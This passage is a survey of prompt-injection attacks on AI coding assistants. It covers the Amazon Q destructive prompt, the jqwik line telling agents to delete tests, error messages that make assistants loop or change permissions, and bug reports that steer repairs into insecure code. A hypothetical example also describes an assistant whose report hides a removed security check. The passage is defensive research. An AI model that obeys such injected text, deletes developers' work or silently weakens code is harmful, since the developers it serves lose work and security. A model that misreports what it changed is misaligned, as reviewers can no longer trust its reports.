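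The difference is larger when the attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 2% of the time would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 129 tries. Real tries aren't independent, particularly when a program uses each failure to improve the next try, but the formula shows how a small rate per run can become a large rate per target.

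The search used by Lee and colleagues may run the agent up to 129 times for each combination of a user's task and an attacker's objective. It stops at the first success and counts the combination as one success, however many runs it took. Their method reached an average success rate of 61.4% across seven models, compared with 5.1% for a similar attack without the adaptive search. A developer who reads 61.4% as the risk from one hostile comment would overestimate that risk considerably, though the figure may be fair for an attacker who can first test attacks on a copy of the same agent.

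In Chen and colleagues' tests on Claude Code, the success rate was much higher per goal than per combination of goal and disguise. They tried 39 disguises for the injected text on each of the nine goals, making 351 combinations, and revised each combination up to ten times. The attack succeeded for 5 of the 9 goals (56%) but for only 46 of the 351 combinations (13%). The rate per run must be lower still, because they stopped testing a combination once it succeeded, while many of the failed combinations were run several times.

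Of those 46 successes, 33 came from a single goal, making the assistant repeat a fixed phrase. Without that goal, the rate per combination drops to 13 of 312, or about 4%, and none of those 13 successes involved changing a file. A combined rate of 13% for "attacks on a coding assistant" would therefore consist mostly of the assistant repeating a harmless phrase.

Researchers can measure how well an attack works without rehearsal by developing it on one set of tasks and testing it on another. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) allow only one attempt on each new task, with no feedback. When they removed the part of their system that periodically reviews its findings, the success rate during the search for attacks hardly changed, falling from 74.0% to 72.5%, but the rate on new tasks fell by almost 18 percentage points. Success during the search is therefore a poor guide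 to how well an attack will work on a project it hasn't been tried on.

Repeating the same attack unchanged shows how much the result depends on chance. Isbarov and colleagues ran each scenario five times, and on GitHub no scenario's outcome changed between runs. Many of their attacks depend on fixed features of the setup, such as where GitHub's software stores a credential. The details of newly written code seem to vary much more.

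### Damage that would have happened anyway

Assistants write wrong and unsafe code even without an attacker, so some attacked runs would have ended in damage anyway. Clean runs, which repeat the same task without the payload, show how often this happens.

A memory file contains project instructions that an assistant loads at the start of a session. Santos de Moura and colleagues gave assistants the same 36 tasks with and without a malicious memory file, which produced 204 usable pairs of programs. In 15 pairs, the program was secure without the file and insecure with it. Counting only these pairs would give a sabotage rate of about 7%. But in another 15 pairs the reverse was true, so the net effect was zero.

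Chance variation would produce this pattern. The pattern doesn't prove that the file was harmless, because each task ran only once under each condition, so a small effect could easily be missed. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend running each task several times and reporting how many tasks got worse with the payload and how many got better.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a comment on the date library tries to make the assistant remove the input check that rejects malformed dates. An experimenter does 50 attacked runs and 50 clean runs, then gives each resulting program a malformed date. The check is missing after 20 of the attacked runs and 4 of the clean ones.

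The raw success rate is 20/50, or 40%, and the clean-run rate is 4/50, or 8%. The difference, 32 percentage points, is the better estimate of what the attack added. It suggests that about 4 of the 20 programs would have lacked the input check even without the attack, though it can't show which ones. With only 50 runs on each side, the estimate is rough, and a standard 95% confidence interval is about 16 to 48 percentage points.

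Now suppose 14 of the 20 damaged programs also pass the tests the developer can see, and the assistant's report doesn't mention the missing check. The rate of unnoticed sabotage is then 14/50, or 28%. "Unnoticed" here means only that the visible tests and the report don't reveal the problem, since a developer who reads the changed code might still spot it.

Like the 40%, the 28% is a raw rate, and it should be compared with the rate of unnoticed damage in clean runs. Subtracting 8 points would be wrong, because some of the four damaged clean runs may have failed the tests or come with an honest report. If two of them went unnoticed, the clean-run rate would be 4% and the excess 24 points.

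A test needs another success check to decide whether the assistant's report mentions the damage, and that check can also be wrong. Santos de Moura and colleagues searched the assistants' closing messages for the name of the malicious file and for descriptions of an attack, then read each match themselves. They note that the search can miss a paraphrase. In the invented example, each missed admission would make the sabotage look stealthier than it was.

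### What a report of a sabotage rate should state

A published success rate should be accompanied by the goal, the injection path and the developer's task. In CIPR's main experiment, the same kind of attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the developer asked the assistant to run the tests and in 8.6% when the developer asked it to fix a bug.

A test report should name both the model and the harness. In the study by Chen and colleagues, "Claude Code" means Anthropic's harness running another company's model, so the result doesn't describe Claude. The harness can matter as much as the model. With GPT-5.4 and the same test-running task, Zhu and colleagues measured a success rate of 44.7% in Codex and 13.1% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

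The assistant's permissions are easy to leave out of a report, and they probably make a large difference to the success rate. Both of these studies let the assistant act without approval, so nobody had the chance to refuse a command. Their rates therefore apply to developers who work that way, and may be too high for those who approve each command. The success rate should appear with the number of tries per target, so that readers can tell an effective attack from one that was repeated until it worked, and with the clean-run rate, so that they can tell sabotage from ordinary bad code.

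Finally, a report should state how often the assistant completed the developer's task, because an assistant that does very little will also do little harm. In CIPR, very terse requests lowered the theft rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, but they also lowered task completion from 62.3% to 54.7%. The share of runs in which the assistant finished the task without falling for the attack changed little, from 42.5% to 40.5%.

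## Deleting files and blocking work

Developers are more likely to notice deletion and obstruction than other forms of sabotage, because something is missing or the work never finishes. In two public incidents, ordinary software updates carried instructions to delete things, though neither incident is known to have destroyed anything. The best evidence on obstruction comes from an experiment in which a false error message kept assistants repeating one step, which raised the cost of the task to hundreds or thousands of times the normal amount.

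### The prompt inside Amazon Q

Amazon Q is the coding assistant of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In July 2025, an attacker inserted a prompt into its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The prompt instructed the assistant to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, and AWS unknowingly released the extension with this prompt in version 1.84.0. The extension had about 964,000 installs, but that isn't the number of people who received this version.

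The attacker exploited a flaw in AWS's build service, CodeBuild. In a bulletin on the service, AWS (2025) explains that an outsider could submit a pull request that, if CodeBuild built it automatically, extracted the repository's access token from the build environment's memory. The attacker stole the token for the extension's repository this way. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had inappropriately broad permissions, which let the attacker commit malicious code. The next release automatically included that code.

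AWS published its first notice on 23 July, after it had replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85. In it, AWS described an attempted "potentially unapproved code modification" and said that no production services or end users were affected. On 25 July, AWS revised the notice to acknowledge that the malicious code had gone out with the extension, and published the CodeBuild bulletin. McLaughlin, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, criticised the company for being slow to tell customers.

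There are two explanations of why nothing happened. AWS says that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from executing, so it changed no services or customer environments. According to *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry in the security company Tenable's vulnerability database, the code did run when the editor launched the extension, but the error prevented it from successfully calling Amazon Q's command-line tool. The person who claimed responsibility said the code was deliberately defective. The two explanations differ only about intent, and the code can't show which is right because a deliberate syntax error looks the same as an accidental one.

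On either account, the prompt apparently never reached the assistant. The incident therefore shows that an attacker could distribute a destructive prompt widely, but not whether Amazon Q would have followed it. AWS itself says that no customer was affected, which is plausible because the error was in the code and would have had the same effect on every machine.

The prompt's route to the assistant was also unusual. A program on the developer's own computer would have delivered it, so the assistant might well have treated it as a request from the developer.

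### A test library that told assistants to delete tests

On 25 May 2026, Johannes Link, the maintainer of the Java testing library jqwik, released version 1.10.0, which printed a line telling AI assistants to delete all jqwik tests and code whenever it ran. Link wrote the instruction himself, so no one had to break into the project to add it. The line disappeared from an interactive terminal before anyone could read it, but it remained in build logs and in the captured output that coding assistants read.

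Developer Ramon Batllet noticed the line in his logs two days later, after an automated tool had updated the library. According to Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), he took the compiled library apart to find the source of the line, then reported it to jqwik and the Claude Code project.

According to Jacobs in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, Link thinks the harms of generative AI, from environmental damage to misinformation, outweigh its benefits. He did not want coding assistants to use jqwik at all. In the GitHub discussion, he called the line "openly communicated resistance", as quoted in OSnews' *Open source project contains hidden instruction for "AI" agents*, and found it funny that supporters of generative AI should complain about destroying other people's work. The OSnews article takes his side, arguing that people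 who let an assistant build someone else's code into their project without knowing what the code does have only themselves to blame.

Batllet accepted that a maintainer might want to defend a project against AI, but objected that Link had chosen a "maximally destructive" instruction with no warning and no way to opt out, and that the harm would fall on the person whose work the assistant deleted. Хакер's *Разработчик внедрил в свой код вредоносный промпт для борьбы с ИИ* (2026) reports a similar view from HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero. He could understand maintainers nudging their users, but thought Link had gone too far by hiding the message and by targeting the users' own tests as well as the library's code.

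The critics seem to have the better argument. Link's resistance was only partly open, because the original release notes discouraged using jqwik with coding agents but didn't mention the hidden line. Many people also wouldn't have read the notes, since jqwik can arrive through an automatic update or as a dependency of another package. If an assistant had obeyed the line and deleted a developer's tests, that would have been sabotage under the working definition, whatever Link's motives. Snyk, however, calls the release protestware, meaning software altered by its maintainer as a protest, and says it isn't a real attack.

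Accounts conflict on whether any assistant obeyed. Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, an article on a Romanian technology site, cites The Register and claims that several assistants followed the instruction and removed important files. It doesn't name any assistant, project or user. Herm-an's Workshop (2026), a blog that lists The Register as a source, also says the trap worked.

No first-hand report identifies an assistant that obeyed the instruction, and the first-hand evidence that exists shows a refusal. Batllet's two GitHub reports (also described in *when the maintainer is the attacker*) include a sample of the test output that others can reproduce. In his run, Claude Code flagged the instruction the first time it ran the tests, refused to act on it and traced it to the library. Jacobs and Хакер also report that Claude ignored the instruction, but they are repeating Batllet's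 observation, so the evidence is still one refusal by one assistant.

Present evidence does not support the claim that several assistants destroyed files, though one may have. A developer who finds some tests missing may not connect the loss with a line that was invisible in the terminal, and Snyk warns that a weaker assistant could have deleted files without leaving a useful record.

After the criticism, Link disclosed the line in the release notes. Version 1.10.1 no longer includes the instruction to delete files, and it hides its message only if the user turns that feature on. The new message tells assistants not to use the library and to ignore its test results. Snyk describes this as non-destructive. It doesn't call for deleting files, but an assistant that ignored failing tests might still report that a broken program works. Link said he was receiving threats and would not comment further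 before consulting a lawyer.

### Orders that look like repairs

The jqwik line may have been easy for Claude Code to reject because it was a bare order unrelated to the task. *CARI* tests instructions that appear to be part of the repair. The researchers built a small to-do application in Python, Go, Java and Rust, and asked an assistant to diagnose and repair a failure, such as a failed test of the connection between the application and its server. The attacker controls only the server's replies. When the assistant's request fails, the server returns an error message that gives a plausible cause and instructions to fix it by taking some action on the developer's machine.

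The experiment has ten attack goals, each with its own success check. Describing the action without carrying it out doesn't count. Five goals involve collecting or stealing information. Four change the development environment by installing the attacker's package, loosening a file's permissions, adding a key for remote login, or deleting a record of the assistant's actions. The last traps the assistant in a loop.

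The researchers ran every goal 15 times with each of five models in each of the four languages, using mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness. The attack succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 runs, or 94.8%. They tested only the Python version in commercial harnesses, where the success rate was lower. It fell from 84.7% in the research harness to 61.3% in Codex for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither is its maker's strongest model, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

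*CARI*'s one deletion goal succeeded in all 300 runs with the research harness and in every run on Codex and Claude Code. So Claude Code deleted a file because an error message told it to, although it had refused the similar order from jqwik. But the file was a mock log of the assistant's past actions, and clearing an old log is ordinary maintenance. An assistant that clears a log might still refuse to delete a folder of tests, a goal *CARI* did not include.

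The wording of the message also made a large difference. Loosening a file's permissions worked in 299 of 300 runs with the research harness but never on Codex or Claude Code. Rewording the message without changing the action raised the success rate to 46.7% on Codex and 40.0% on Claude Code, so at least part of the original resistance must have been a reaction to the wording. This fits Ye and colleagues' argument that models depend heavily on recognising familiar kinds of attack.

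In another experiment, *CARI* kept the wording of the text fixed and varied where the assistant encountered it. With GPT-5.4-mini, the text succeeded in 8.9% of runs when it was in a debugging document, 35.6% when it was in a log, and 93.3% when the server returned it in response to the assistant's own request. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. The task directed the assistant to the text in every case, so a failure to see it doesn't explain the difference. But text written as a diagnosis probably sounds more natural in an error message than in documentation, which may account for some of the gap. Only one of the three goals in this comparison, changing file permissions, resembles sabotage, while the other two were about information.

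### The cost of an endless retry

The looping attack, which *CARI* calls "workflow-level denial of service", exploits how assistants debug. The server returns an error message that attributes the failure to an incomplete repair of a cache (a store of temporary data) and includes instructions to rebuild the cache and test again. The message also states that failures are expected until a certain number of attempts. Every new test goes to the same server, which can repeat the message. The attack succeeds only if the assistant completes all the retries, of which there were 100 in the main experiment.

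It succeeded in 85.3% of runs overall, but only half the time with GPT-5.4-mini. On the Python version, the rate was 46.7% in Codex and 80.0% in Claude Code. The researchers measured the damage as an amplification factor:

*amplification = tokens used under attack / tokens used for the clean task*

They calculated this for the Python version with two retry limits, leaving out the runs in which the attack failed.

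| Model | Clean task | 50 retries | 100 retries | Amplification at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5,500 tokens | 1.23 million | 2.7 million | 491× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6,200 tokens | 1.46 million | 3.5 million | 561× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,100 tokens | 1.60 million | 4.0 million | 783× |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3,700 tokens | 1.88 million | 4.9 million | 1,340× |
| Codestral-2508 | 9,500 tokens | 13.2 million | 45.0 million | 4,755× |

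Doubling the number of retries more than doubled the tokens each model used. This is probably because the prompt grows with each step, so later retries use more tokens than earlier ones.

*CARI* reports an overall amplification of 2,004×, which is the average token use under attack divided by the average for a clean task. Codestral alone used about three-quarters of the tokens in the attacked runs, so the table's median, 783×, better represents a typical model. Including failed attacks lowers the expected amplification further. GPT-5.4-mini completed the loop in 53.3% of the Python runs, so if a failed attack uses about as many tokens as a clean task, the average amplification over all attacked runs is roughly 262×, compared with 491× in the table.

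These numbers also depend on the researchers' choices. They picked the number of retries, and their harness didn't limit how many steps an assistant could take. The clean task was also very small, so any long loop looks enormous by comparison. The experiment does show that an outsider can decide how long an assistant keeps working, and most of these models continued to the end.

### What limits the damage

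Command approval is the most direct protection against deletion, because the developer can see the command and refuse it. But a harness that asks about every command is tiresome to use, and most harnesses run some commands automatically. In *CARI*, Codex and Claude Code ran shell commands without approval.

Commands that seem too harmless to need approval can be exploited. Until 17 July 2025, Amazon Q could run three common commands for searching and printing text without asking the developer. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges outside research showing that a malicious file could exploit this, and says the commands now need confirmation. A single approval can also cover more than the developer realises. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that could let commands in a project's configuration files run automatically once the user had agreed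 to trust the project. Even a developer who reads every request may approve a harmful one, for example if the assistant claims that the tests it wants to delete are out of date.

A sandbox can keep the assistant out of the developer's photographs, other projects and system files, even when no one is watching. But the project itself must be writable for at least part of the task, because the assistant has to edit it, and the tests are usually in the same place. Snyk recommends taking away write access while the assistant installs packages and runs tests. This would stop a deletion during the test run, but the tests' output stays in the prompt, and the assistant could still act on it once it can write again. Letting the assistant work on a disposable copy is safer, provided the developer checks for missing files before accepting the result.

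Many sandboxes also block the network, which helps much more against theft than against deletion. A thief has to get the secret out of the machine. In one of the Amazon Q flaws, injected text could leak data through commands that normally test a network connection, and blocking outside connections would have prevented that leak. Deleting a local folder needs no connection. Blocking the network does protect cloud resources, because the assistant has to contact the cloud service to delete them, but developers often need the assistant to have that access.

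Narrow credentials limit what an assistant can do in the cloud. If the developer's cloud key can only read a database, an assistant using that key can't delete it, whatever a prompt tells it. In the Amazon Q attack, a token without write permission would not have let the attacker change the extension in the first place. AWS now advises customers to revoke write permissions that a build doesn't absolutely need. But some jobs need them, such as releasing a new version or removing an old server. Narrow credentials also don't protect files on the developer's own disk, which the assistant can usually delete with the developer's ordinary rights.

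Version control keeps a history of a project's files, which makes many deletions easy to reverse. If an assistant had followed jqwik's instruction to delete tests, a developer who had committed them (saved them to that history) could have restored them quickly. Snyk suggests searching the history for unexplained deletions after any assisted run with jqwik 1.10.0. But version control can restore only what someone has committed. An afternoon's uncommitted changes may be lost permanently, as may private settings files that the project deliberately leaves out of its history. Version control also can't restore a cloud database or server, even if the code that created it is safe. The history itself is at risk if it exists only on the developer's machine, or if the assistant's credentials let it overwrite the shared copy.

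Backups can cover these gaps if they are out of the assistant's reach. A second copy in the same cloud account offers little protection when one key can delete both. A separate account with different credentials is much better, ideally one where nobody can delete recent copies. The developer will still lose whatever changed after the last backup, and can't be sure a backup works without trying to restore it.

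None of this recovers time or tokens lost to a loop. Approval may help if a person gives it, since most people would become suspicious long before the hundredth identical request. An automatic reviewer that judges each command separately might allow them all, because rerunning a test is normal. In *CARI*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still carried out the attack in 94.7% of runs after a general warning about unsafe error messages, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 66.0%. A stricter policy that banned specific kinds of action, including retry loops set by an attacker, stopped the looping attack completely without blocking the legitimate retries used for comparison. Across all ten goals, however, the same policy cut the share of legitimate requests completed to 60.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.7% for GPT-5.4-mini.

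A cap on token use can stop a loop without the model recognising an attack. In the Python experiment, a limit of 100,000 tokens was more than ten times what any clean task used, and would have stopped every 50-retry loop before it reached a tenth of the tokens it actually used. Setting a limit is harder in real projects, because a difficult bug can take many attempts. A cap low enough to stop every loop early would also interrupt some legitimate work, and an attacker who only wants to block a task could succeed by making the assistant reach the cap.

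## Making code unsafe while it still works

A missing security check, unlike a deleted test folder, often changes nothing in ordinary use. The developer asks for a repair, gets it, and sees the tests pass. In one experiment with three models, about half of the attempts to cause this kind of damage succeeded, even though the attacker could change only the text of a bug report.

### How a weakness gets into working code

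Suppose the date library can also load lists of public holidays, which it keeps in a folder of its own. The function that reads these lists accepts only file names that the developer has approved. A stranger comments on the leap-year issue that the approved list causes errors for new countries and that the repair should remove it. The assistant fixes the leap-year rule and also makes this change:

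```python
# Before
def read_holidays(filename):
    if filename not in APPROVED_FILES:
        raise ValueError("unknown holiday file")
    return open("holidays/" + filename).read()

# After
def read_holidays(filename):
    return open("holidays/" + filename).read()
```

The project has one test for this function:

```python
def test_read_holidays():
    assert "2026-12-25" in read_holidays("france.txt")
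```

The test passes before and after the change because it requests an approved file. To catch the problem, the project would need another test that requests an unapproved file and checks for an error.

The developer sees that 29 February now works, merges the change and releases a new version. The change does no harm until somebody uses the library in a website that lets visitors choose the holiday file. A visitor could then enter a file name that leads outside the holiday folder and read other files on the server. The attacker knows what to look for and, if the project is public, can read its code to see whether the developer accepted the change.

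*When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that many projects merge changes automatically once the tests pass, and that maintainers under time pressure may approve them with minimal review.

Tests mostly check what a program should do, but security often depends on what it should refuse to do. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), which studies self-modifying coding agents and poisoned benchmarks, gives an example in which the safe version of a program checks whether the user may see each record and the unsafe version omits this check. Both versions pass because the tests confirm only that the requested records come back.

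### Insecure instructions in code comments

The simplest experiments give a model unfinished code that already contains an insecure instruction. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, wrote 700 small request handlers, the parts of a web application that respond to a visitor. Each contained a comment, marked as a task, that described something insecure for the model to add.

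The handlers covered ten classes of web weakness: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, command injection, path traversal (the problem in the holiday example), server-side request forgery, XPath injection, misconfigured cross-origin sharing, open redirects, unsafe deserialization, and disclosure of sensitive information. In most of these, the program uses input without properly checking or restricting it.

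Munir and colleagues tested ten publicly downloadable models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Four were base models, trained only to continue text, and six had further training to follow instructions. Each model completed all 700 handlers once, along with 700 ordinary Python tasks that contained no insecure instruction. The researchers then ran five detectors on the results and counted any weakness of at least medium severity, whether or not it was the one requested in the comment.

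Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completed handlers contained a weakness, depending on the model, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% of the ordinary tasks. Of the vulnerable handlers, 86% to 91% were rated high or critical in severity. Larger models and models specialised in code did no better. The base models averaged 86.5% and the instruction-trained models 84.5%, so the tendency seems to exist before instruction training.

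One detector could have inflated the result because it searched for patterns that might closely match what the comments requested. When Munir and colleagues excluded that detector, the rate was still about 62% to 79% for eight of the models and 46% to 54% for the other two.

The comparison with ordinary tasks is less reliable because, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge, the two sets differ in content as well as in the instruction. Every handler passes a visitor's input to a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks leave little room for a security flaw. The vulnerability rate was 17 to 49 times higher for the handlers, but some of that difference must come from the type of task. A fairer test would have used the same handlers with the insecure instruction removed or replaced.

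The experiment also measures only whether a model complies with an instruction it has already received. Munir and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could get the comment in front of an assistant, or whether a developer would accept the resulting code. Their prompt told the model to complete every part marked as a task, so a model that carried out the comment was doing what its user had asked. In the example they print, the comment asks for a handler that runs an operating system command named by the visitor, which would be hard to write safely. The results are therefore good evidence that these models seldom object to insecure work, but weaker evidence that they cannot tell a stranger's instructions from the developer's. They also provide little evidence about commercial assistants, which use much larger models and add their own instructions and filters.

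### Bug reports that change the repair

Several other studies are more realistic because the agent has to find and fix a real bug in a whole project. They use SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs from open-source Python projects, with tests that check whether a patch (a set of code changes) fixes each bug. The attacker can change only the bug report.

Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, added suggestions to bug reports that looked like ordinary advice from a developer. An attack counted as a success only if the patch fixed the bug, passed all the tests and contained the weakness the attacker wanted. They tested four models in three harnesses, trying to introduce four weaknesses. With GPT-5 Mini in the OpenHands harness, 40.7% of attempts to expose private information succeeded.

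That weakness was much easier to introduce than the others. Averaged over all four weaknesses, the success rate for each harness was between 9.7% and 14.7%. Peng and colleagues suggest that extra logging, which can expose private information, looks like harmless help with debugging, while models have learned to avoid more obvious dangers such as running text as code. They also report an overall range of 18.1% to 62.9%. This lies entirely above those averages, so they must have calculated it differently.

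Chen, He and colleagues report much higher rates from 12 combinations of harness and model. Between 71% and 91% of the correct patches contained the weakness, compared with at most 20% for three earlier attack methods they adapted. But these percentages leave out the bugs that the agent failed to fix. Where the rate was 91%, the agent fixed only 11% of the bugs, so about 10% of all attempts produced a patch that was both correct and vulnerable. The highest rate calculated this way is about 39%, for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.

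A weakness in the code may also be hard to exploit. When Chen, He and colleagues tried to trigger the weaknesses, they succeeded with between 10% and 73% of the correct patches. They regard this as a lower bound because they tried only a few inputs. Their attack also allowed up to ten revisions of each bug report based on the agent's patches, an advantage that an attacker who posts a single report wouldn't have.

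In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models on the same attacked bug reports. They wrote five attacked versions of the report for each of 150 bugs, 750 in all, and tried to introduce command execution, unsafe deserialization, path traversal, denial of service, or weak hashing (scrambling sensitive data with an outdated method). All three models ran in mini-SWE-agent, the research harness also used in *CARI*.

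| Model | Bug fixed, ordinary report | Bug fixed, attacked report | Weakness added | Bug fixed and weakness added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% |

The attack hardly interfered with the repairs, so a developer could not have noticed it from a drop in quality. GPT-5-Mini even fixed more bugs when the report was malicious, perhaps because the malicious reports gave more detailed guidance. Weak hashing had the highest success rate, 64.0% with MiniMax-M2.5. Path traversal was harder, at 40.0% with DeepSeek-R, possibly because changes to file handling are more likely to break a test.

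Trad and colleagues ran the patched programs and confirmed that the added code could do what the attacker wanted. However, that code takes its dangerous input from an environment variable, a setting on the machine where the program runs. An outsider can't normally change such settings, so many of these weaknesses would be useful only to an attacker who already had some access. The researchers also kept only the bug reports that had worked at least once on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

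They then tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on the 206 reports that had fooled all three of the others. It fixed the bug and added the weakness in 85.4% of them. This doesn't support Trad and colleagues' conclusion that better coding models might be easier to fool because they follow instructions so well, since these were the most effective of the 750 reports. Even if Claude Opus 4.5 had resisted all the others, the attack would have succeeded about 23% of the time, but its actual success rate across all 750 could be higher or lower than it was against the weaker models.

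An attacker can also report a bug that doesn't exist. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, wrote 51 false bug reports for five well-known Python projects and gave them to SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. In 14 reports, they claimed that an earlier security fix was itself the problem, and the agent undid the fix in 13 cases. Another 14 were meant to make the agent add insecure code, which it did in 10 cases. Ten were meant to plant code that could leak secrets or run commands during automated testing, and the agent wrote that code every time. The other 13 were meant only to waste time and computing power. Two experts judged that the patch achieved the attacker's aim in 46 of the 51 cases. Unlike in the other studies, a patch could count as a success even if it failed the project's tests.

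Writing a false report with a small model cost the attacker about $0.0003, while processing each report with the agent cost an average of $0.87.

### Weaknesses that nobody asked for

How often assistants write unsafe code without an attacker varies widely by task. Peng and colleagues found weaknesses in 4.3% to 6.0% of correct patches for unmodified bug reports. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness passed the functional tests in 93.0% of tasks but the security tests in only 28.5% on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks with separate tests for function and security.

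SusVibes covers 77 types of weakness, so its tasks give a model many more chances to make a security mistake than fixing an ordinary bug does. This makes the comparison in *Hidden in the Comments* look even weaker. If models often fail on security-sensitive tasks without any bad advice, the 1.7% to 5.1% from ordinary tasks could greatly underestimate how often the web handlers would have been insecure anyway.

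| Study | Comparison without the injected instruction | How well it isolates the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Unmodified bug reports from the same benchmark | Well, for the models and weaknesses with both rates |
| Munir and colleagues | Different, mostly less sensitive tasks | Poorly, because the tasks differ too |
| Trad and colleagues | Ordinary reports, but only to measure how often the bug is fixed | Fairly well, because the check looks for specific code the attacker requested |
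| Chen, He and colleagues | Ordinary reports for the repair rate, and three weaker attacks | Fairly well, because the weaker attacks seldom produce the weakness |
| Przymus and colleagues | None | Fairly well, because experts compared each patch with the attacker's aim |

*When "Correct" Is Not Safe* compares runs with and without the attack, and the results differ greatly between two of its models. With Kimi-K2, the rate of information exposure rose from 0.8% without the attack to 54.2% with it, so the injected text accounts for almost all of the weaknesses. With Qwen3-Coder, the rate rose from 9.5% to 19.0%, so about half of the weaknesses counted as successful attacks on that model would probably have appeared anyway.

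Insecure code already in a project can also lead an assistant to write insecure code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this with a matched comparison, which *Hidden in the Comments* lacks. They prepared 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each pair had the same task in two versions of a project, one of which had more secure versions of similar code elsewhere. The share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. In a second set of 96 web tasks, insecure but unrelated applications in the same repository made a much smaller difference, 3.4 points on average.

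This experiment included some of the strongest models of 2026, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the C and C++ tasks. It had no attacker, and Sun and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberately planted weak code. Still, it suggests that one successful injection could have effects long after the malicious comment is gone, because the assistant may copy the weakness into new code during later, innocent tasks that would look like clean runs.

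### What the remedies catch and miss

Keeping tests where the assistant can't edit them prevents it from rewriting one to let a bad change pass. An attacker could realistically aim for such a rewrite. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which the goal of one scenario was to get a coding agent to make a test always pass.

Protecting tests from changes doesn't help against a weakness the tests don't cover. In the experiment by Trad and colleagues, the attacker couldn't change the tests, and an attack counted only if the patch passed them, yet about half of the attacks succeeded. In the study by Przymus and colleagues, the projects' own test suites clearly failed for only 12 of the 51 patches. They did better against patches that removed security fixes, failing for 7 of 14, perhaps because developers had added tests along with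 some of the fixes. They failed for none of the ten patches that attacked the testing environment.

Security tests written for the particular change could fill part of this gap. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* describes FALCON, a tool that attacks the functions an assistant has just modified. If an attack exposes a problem, FALCON shows that attack to the assistant, which tries again, up to five times. This raised the security pass rate in every reported configuration and largely preserved working features. But the benchmark contains only the assistant's own mistakes. FALCON also used the same model to write and attack the code, so both steps could miss a danger the model doesn't recognise.

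Static analysis is cheap enough to run on every change. It missed most of the sabotage in these experiments:

- On the successful patches from Trad and colleagues, Semgrep flagged between 31.6% and 39.6%, and Bandit between 10.4% and 13.2%.
- In *Hidden in the Comments*, Bandit found 21.4% of the vulnerable completions, and a tool that traces untrusted input through the code found 32.1%.
- CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches from Przymus and colleagues.

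These tools work best when the weakness involves a recognisably dangerous operation, such as running a system command. Trad and colleagues found Semgrep weaker on path traversal and denial of service, which depend more on context. The missing line in the holiday example would be hard to detect for the same reason, since opening a file is dangerous only if an outsider can choose its name.

A second language model can assess the purpose of a change as well as its text. In *Hidden in the Comments*, a small model found 71.0% of the vulnerable completions, more than twice as many as either static tool. All three together found 78.4%, still missing about one in five. The true figures may be slightly lower, because the same three tools also helped determine which completions counted as vulnerable.

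Reviewing models had more difficulty with the attacked bug reports. When Trad and colleagues gave four models each patch and the static analysis results, the models judged the patch correctly only 55.4% of the time. Adding the bug report raised the average to 65.9%, and the best reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8%. In 359 of 600 sampled missed attacks, the reviewer accepted the dangerous code as part of a normal repair or feature. In another 161, it looked for an explicit sign of bad intent, which a competent attacker would leave out.

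Filtering reports before the assistant sees them has similar limits. The best filter that Przymus and colleagues tried stopped 24 of their 51 reports, while several models built to detect harmful prompts caught none. When GitHub Copilot reviewed the resulting patches, it included a security hint for 30 of them, but only one hint appeared among its high-confidence comments. Together, the best filter and Copilot could have blocked 35 of the 51 if someone had read Copilot's comments and acted on them.

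Asking the original model to be careful helps less than asking for a separate review. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a general instruction to write secure code reduced the attack success rate on Kimi-K2 only from 54.2% to 43.3%. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to check their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the weakness 69.9% of the time. So a model may write unsafe code even when it can recognize the weakness. All the code in that check was vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how often the agents would wrongly flag safe code.

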